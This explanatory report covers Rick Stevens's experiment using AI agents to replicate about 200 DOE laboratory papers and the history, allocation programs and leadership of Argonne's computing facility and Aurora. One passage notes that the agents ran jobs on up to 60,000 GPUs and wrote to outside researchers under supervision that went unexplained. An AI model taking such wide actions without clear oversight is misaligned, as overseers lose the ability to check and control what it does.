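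Stevens has been testing AI agents himself since early 2026. In a talk that OpenAI posted that July, *Building the Future of AI* (2026), he described using them to reproduce papers from DOE's laboratories. He gave the agents the full paper and told them to repeat the work and show every step, much as he would with a graduate student. They planned the work, found or wrote the software, ran it on about 20 computing systems, including Aurora, and compared their results with the published ones.

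The agents had worked through about 200 papers by the time of the talk. On average, they scored about 7.5 out of 10 for how much of a paper they covered and about 8 for how closely their results matched the paper's. They did best on theory. Most failures came from missing or proprietary software, missing data, or calculations that were too large. When the code and data were public and the job could run on a workstation, the agents could almost always reproduce the paper.

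These scores need some caution because another agent marked the work, using a scheme also written by agents. One of Stevens's examples is more convincing. An agent working on a paper only days old noticed that a supporting data file was missing and emailed the authors, who sent it. The agent still could not reproduce one result, so Stevens suggested looking for a mistake in the paper. After about a hundred attempts, the agent found an error that reproduced the paper's figures exactly.

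Stevens concludes from the experiment that journals should make this kind of replication part of peer review and that DOE should publish more openly. By his count, only about 100,000 of the roughly 250,000 papers from the ten Office of Science laboratories since 2000 are freely available. Taxpayers paid for the rest, and he said that keeping them out of the open literature "seems like a crime".

He and colleagues at other laboratories are also using the experiment to estimate how much DOE should spend on people, computers and AI use for Genesis. They planned to reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days with 200 to 300 agents, probably at Amazon's expense, and expected to succeed with 70% to 85% of them. His first hundred or so papers took about 20 billion tokens, so the larger run might take around 200 billion. He guesses that original research would take 10 to 30 times as much effort as repeating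 old work.

Stevens speaks about very capable AI with more excitement than alarm. In San Jose he compared it to the Industrial Revolution, with data centers turning electricity into "cognitive labor" as steam engines had turned heat into mechanical work. He called the relationship between people and such an engine "the question of our age" and asked what goals it should serve, but left both questions for his listeners to answer. In a 2026 GovCIO Media & Research interview, *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, he again compared the urgency of the national effort to that of the Manhattan Project.

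Stevens said much less about safety in his 2026 talk than in his Senate testimony. His agents could access Argonne's largest machines, run jobs on up to 60,000 GPUs and write to strangers. He said they did so "with proper supervision" but did not explain what that involved. If alignment is still as unsolved as he told the Senate, the details of that supervision matter, particularly if DOE gives similar agents to thousands of scientists.

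### Should public laboratories train their own models?

The case against it is mostly about cost and speed, and Stevens supplied some of the evidence himself. He told the Senate that leading AI groups had about 1,000 people working on a handful of models and still took a year or so to produce each major system. A laboratory that cannot match that will finish models that are already out of date. Arcee took six months to work up to a model with 400 billion parameters, the size that AuroraGPT's planners had set as a goal. (Arcee's design uses only part of the model at a time, which makes it cheaper to train than a conventional one of that size.)

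In his 2023 testimony, Stevens himself raised the question of why DOE should not simply use commercial systems such as GPT-4. He said researchers should use them as much as possible, but gave three reasons for DOE to go further. DOE has thousands of times more scientific data than the largest models had trained on, and companies would never train deeply on it. Scientists need models whose training data they know and whose answers they can check. Some work, including nuclear weapons research, has to stay on secure computers.

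These are good reasons for DOE to control its data and keep its own copies of models, but DOE can do both without having a laboratory train the models. Under the Arcee arrangement, DOE's scientists choose which data to release and help test the model, and the laboratories can run it on their own machines. The case for training in-house is strongest for classified work, where DOE could not as easily give the data to an outside company, and for specialized models such as AERIS that have little commercial value.

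For his replication experiment, Stevens ran his agents on OpenAI's GPT or on a rival he jokingly called "the Arch Enemy", presumably Anthropic's Claude. He did not rely on AuroraGPT.

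## The directors of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility

Michael Papka has directed the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) for 16 of its 20 years. He is in charge of Aurora and several smaller machines, which 2,103 people used in fiscal year 2025, according to the ALCF. But other people, or a committee of which he is only one member, choose the projects that get most of Aurora's computing time.

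### Three directors since 2006

Ray Bair set up the facility in 2006 and was its first director. He then moved to the CELS directorate's staff to lead its strategic planning. Pete Beckman, who had been the facility's chief architect, took over as acting director, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Beckman specialized in systems software and had built Linux clusters at Los Alamos and managed engineers at the software company Turbolinux. His first tasks at the ALCF were to get an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer through its acceptance tests, recruit staff and users, and get the new organization running routinely.

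Beckman later became full director. Argonne's *New institute to tackle exascale computing* dates his directorship from 2008 but does not separate the acting period from the permanent one. In 2010 he left to head the new exascale institute, which Argonne had created to prepare for machines like Aurora.

Papka became interim director in August 2010. The date of his permanent appointment does not seem to be public. The announcement, ALCF's *Michael Papka appointed director of Argonne Leadership Computing Facility*, is undated, and his biographies give 2010 as the start of his tenure. ALCF's *Michael E. Papka* still listed him as division director in August 2026, and there is no sign that he has left since.

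Papka owes much of his career to Rick Stevens. He studied physics at Northern Illinois University and switched to computer science after a part-time job analyzing data from Fermilab. A chance meeting between Stevens and Papka's thesis adviser led to a job for Papka at Argonne, where he turned scientists' simulation data into images. Stevens later supervised his doctorate at the University of Chicago, according to *Meet the Director* (Wolf, 2020). When Papka took over the ALCF, he was already Stevens's deputy in the directorate, and he kept that post.

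### What the director decides

The director manages 155 staff, decides what services the facility offers and plans its next machines. For each new machine, Papka has to work out what scientists will need and what speed and power use manufacturers can achieve. DOE pays for the machines and sets yearly goals for running them. The facility met or exceeded every goal in 2024, according to its own report to DOE, the *Argonne Leadership Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment Report*.

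Scientists who publish their results do not normally pay for computing time. They compete for it, mainly through three programs. The largest is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which Argonne runs jointly with a sister facility at Oak Ridge. DOE's computing program runs the second, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). The third is the director's discretionary time. In 2026 the ALCF added APEX, a program for new uses of AI in science.

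The table gives the current shares, from INCITE (2026) and insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

| Route | Share of time | Who chooses the projects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Managers from Argonne and Oak Ridge, after outside peer review | Very large projects in any science |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% | DOE's computing program, after outside peer review | Projects that serve DOE's mission |
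| Director's discretionary | 10% | ALCF management | Tests, preparation and the facility's own priorities |
| APEX | None published; probably part of the discretionary time | Presumably the ALCF, which runs it | New uses of AI in science |

Papka votes on INCITE awards but cannot decide them alone. Panels of outside scientists rank the proposals, and staff from the Argonne and Oak Ridge facilities check whether each team's software is ready. An awards committee that includes the director and the director of science of each facility then makes the final choice. The committee can give a project fewer hours than its team requested, and it has usually accepted a quarter to a third of new proposals, according to INCITE (2024).

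He has less influence over ALCC. DOE's program managers choose its projects, weighing reviewers' comments against the department's priorities. When DOE created the program, the department's head of computing research was to set ALCC's share of each machine "with input from Facility Directors" (DOE Office of Science, 2009).

These shares apply differently when a machine is new. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) lists the time promised to Aurora's first-year projects in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on one of the machine's 10,624 nodes. INCITE projects had 22.6 million and ALCC projects 5 million. Another 19.8 million, or about 42% of the total, went to the Early Science Program, through which the ALCF prepares scientists' software for a new machine. Martin counts that program as discretionary, so the facility's managers had far more say over Aurora's first year than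 the usual 10% suggests.

By the end of 2025, the split between INCITE and ALCC was closer to the two-to-one ratio implied by their maximum shares of 60% and 30%. The facility's latest annual report lists 29 million node-hours for INCITE and 14 million for ALCC across its machines. Physics received 40% of the INCITE time and biology 17%, according to the ALCF. The report has no separate category for AI, because a project that trains a model of proteins, for example, is counted under biology.

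### How a team gets time to train an AI model

A group led by the University of Michigan trains AI models on data from billions of molecules to find better battery materials. The group used Polaris, an ALCF machine older and smaller than Aurora, to train a model for electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery. It then used Aurora to train a second model for the crystals in electrodes, according to the ALCF (2025).

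A new team with a similar idea in 2026 would probably have started with a small discretionary award, which the ALCF can grant at any time. The team would use it to measure how well its training software ran across many nodes, since a strong INCITE proposal normally includes such tests.

If the team also needed help with the AI, it could have applied to APEX by February 27. The ALCF promised decisions a month later and a start on May 1. According to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026), each successful team gets two years of computing time, subject to a review after the first year, along with an ALCF staff member and a postdoctoral researcher whom the facility hires and pays. The program is meant to prepare projects for INCITE or ALCC.

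The team would apply to INCITE for the main training run, and would not need DOE funding or an American member to do so. The yearly call normally closes in late June, the committee announces its decisions at the end of October, and work starts in January. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* lists expected awards for 2027 of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Aurora. The smaller figure equals all of Aurora for about two days, or a fifth of it for ten days. Because better batteries are part of DOE's mission, the team could also try ALCC, where DOE would make the decision.

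INCITE's timetable is slow for AI research. A team that describes its model in June cannot begin the main run for six months, when better designs may be available. APEX took about two months from deadline to start, so it suits the field better, but its teams must still apply to one of the slower programs if they need a very large award.

### Aurora

Aurora opened almost ten years after DOE ordered it in 2015 from Intel, with the supercomputer maker Cray as a partner. The original plan was for a machine that would be ready in 2018 and perform 180 million billion calculations a second, less than a tenth of Aurora's present peak. In 2017 Intel abandoned the processor it had planned to use, and DOE changed the order to an exascale machine due in 2021. HPE later bought Cray and took over its part of the work.

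In April 2020, Wolf still expected Aurora to go online in 2021. It first entered the TOP500 list in November 2023, in second place, and passed the exascale mark in 2024. *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (Collins, 2025) reports that the ALCF opened Aurora to researchers on January 27, 2025, with more than 70 projects.

Several people and organizations shared responsibility for Aurora. DOE paid for the machine and changed its specification. Intel supplied the processors, including 63,744 GPUs, and HPE supplied the cabinets and the network. Susan Coghlan directed ALCF-3, the project to acquire and install Aurora. Papka had to keep the older machines running in the meantime and make sure scientists could use Aurora when it arrived.

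That preparation went well. The Early Science Program supported 19 teams. Each had an ALCF specialist who spent about a tenth of their time on the team's work for about seven years. The teams had to show that their software used the GPUs, ran efficiently on a fifth of the machine and could be ready for real research within three months. By fall 2024, 16 of the 19 had done so, according to Martin. DOE's $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which also paid for software for other machines, aimed for its programs to run 50 times better than on 2017 systems. Three projects measured this on Aurora and found gains ranging from 84 to 277 times.

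Aurora's hardware has a more mixed record. On the standard TOP500 test, it reached 1.012 billion billion calculations a second. Frontier, the exascale machine at Oak Ridge, reached 1.353 billion billion with a similar theoretical peak and far fewer GPUs, but Aurora scored slightly higher on a lower-precision test for AI. Papka and Coghlan could do little about late or inefficient chips once DOE was committed to Intel, so software readiness is a fairer measure of their leadership.

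Scientists have since used Aurora for work that older machines could not do in a reasonable time. One team searching for cancer drugs screened 50 billion small molecules in about 20 minutes. Others simulate blood flow, fusion reactors and the evolution of the universe. Aurora will be more important to the facility in 2027 because INCITE no longer offers time on Polaris.

### Papka's university posts and his views

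Papka moved his university post from Northern Illinois to the University of Illinois Chicago in August 2022, and is now a professor of computer science there. In September 2024 he became the fifth director of the university's Electronic Visualization Laboratory, which works on virtual reality and ways of displaying complex data. Papka writes in *Michael E. Papka* that he also became founding co-director in 2024 of an institute the university runs with Argonne. He holds two jobs at Argonne as well, so he presumably leaves much of the ALCF's daily management to his deputy, Jini Ramprakash.

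He thinks, above all, that supercomputers should be easier to use. For decades, scientists have submitted a job to a queue, waited their turn and taken the results home to analyze. "I think that day is done," he told Wolf in 2020. He wanted supercomputers to analyze data while an experiment or simulation was still running.

The ALCF has since built much of what he described. It reserves some nodes for urgent work from experiments and lets an experimental team share one account. At DIII-D, a fusion experiment, physicists fire a pulse of hot gas about every 20 minutes. One of their calculations used to take four and a half hours but takes seven minutes on GPUs at the ALCF or at Lawrence Berkeley, so they can adjust the machine before the next pulse. Other users cannot count on the reserved nodes, but reserving them seems worthwhile when a delay would waste time on an expensive experiment.

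Papka treats AI as another service that a public facility should provide. In his *Director's Letter* for the 2025 annual report, he says that the facility's service for running language models gives researchers "a stable, transparent environment for applying AI at scale". He also co-authored a 2025 paper on software for giving scientists access to such models. The letter is about access and training and does not discuss the dangers that Stevens described to the Senate. Papka has addressed the environmental impact of large language models elsewhere, in a 2024 university talk.

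He also supports open access. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use the ALCF, and they can keep their results private only if they pay the cost of the computing. This policy may not apply to every new machine. In his letter, he writes that Tara, Minerva and Janus will support "the broader user community", but he describes Equinox and Solstice separately, as public-private partnerships. This is weak evidence about who will get to use those two, but it fits DOE's plan to share computing power with industry.

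### The leadership team and the next machine

Most of the people who ran the ALCF with Papka in 2017 still do. The table compares a December 2017 chart from Argonne National Laboratory with the team the ALCF listed in January 2026.

| Person | December 2017 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Papka | Division director | Division director |
| Jini Ramprakash | Deputy division director | Deputy division director and project director, ALCF-4 |
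| Katherine Riley | Director of science | Director of science |
| Susan Coghlan | Project director for new machines | Project director, ALCF-3 (Aurora) |
| Kalyan Kumaran | Deputy director of science | Director of technology |
| Bill Allcock | Head of the advanced integration group | Director of operations |
| Mark Fahey | Director of operations | Not listed |
| Ti Leggett | Deputy project director and deputy director of operations | Not listed |
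| Tim Williams | Deputy director of science | Not listed |
| Kevin Harms | Not listed | Technical director, ALCF-4 |
| Taylor Childers | Not listed | Deputy technical director, ALCF-4 |

Riley was one of the facility's first employees in 2007, according to R&D World, and has been there longer than Papka has been director. The ALCF's 2025 science report lists Rick Wagner alongside Allcock as director of operations, so Wagner may be taking over that post.

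ALCF-4 is the project to build Aurora's successor. The ALCF wants the new machine to perform much better than Aurora and to combine simulation, AI and data analysis more closely. The project was still in planning in late 2025, and the ALCF's description of it at that time gave no supplier or delivery date.

Choosing Ramprakash to lead the project keeps it close to the facility's daily work. She was deputy director throughout the long wait for Aurora and saw what happens when a facility depends on a chip that does not yet exist. Harms and Childers, the two technical leaders, are the main new names on the team. The others have worked together for a long time. That should help with a project that may take a decade, but it may also make them slow to question their own habits.

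Ramprakash's team also has to plan around Solstice, which is planned to have more GPUs than Aurora. If Solstice opens first and outside scientists can use it freely, DOE may want ALCF-4 to focus on high-precision simulations, which AI chips are less suited to. If NVIDIA and Oracle keep much of Solstice for themselves, scientists will also need ALCF-4 to train AI models.
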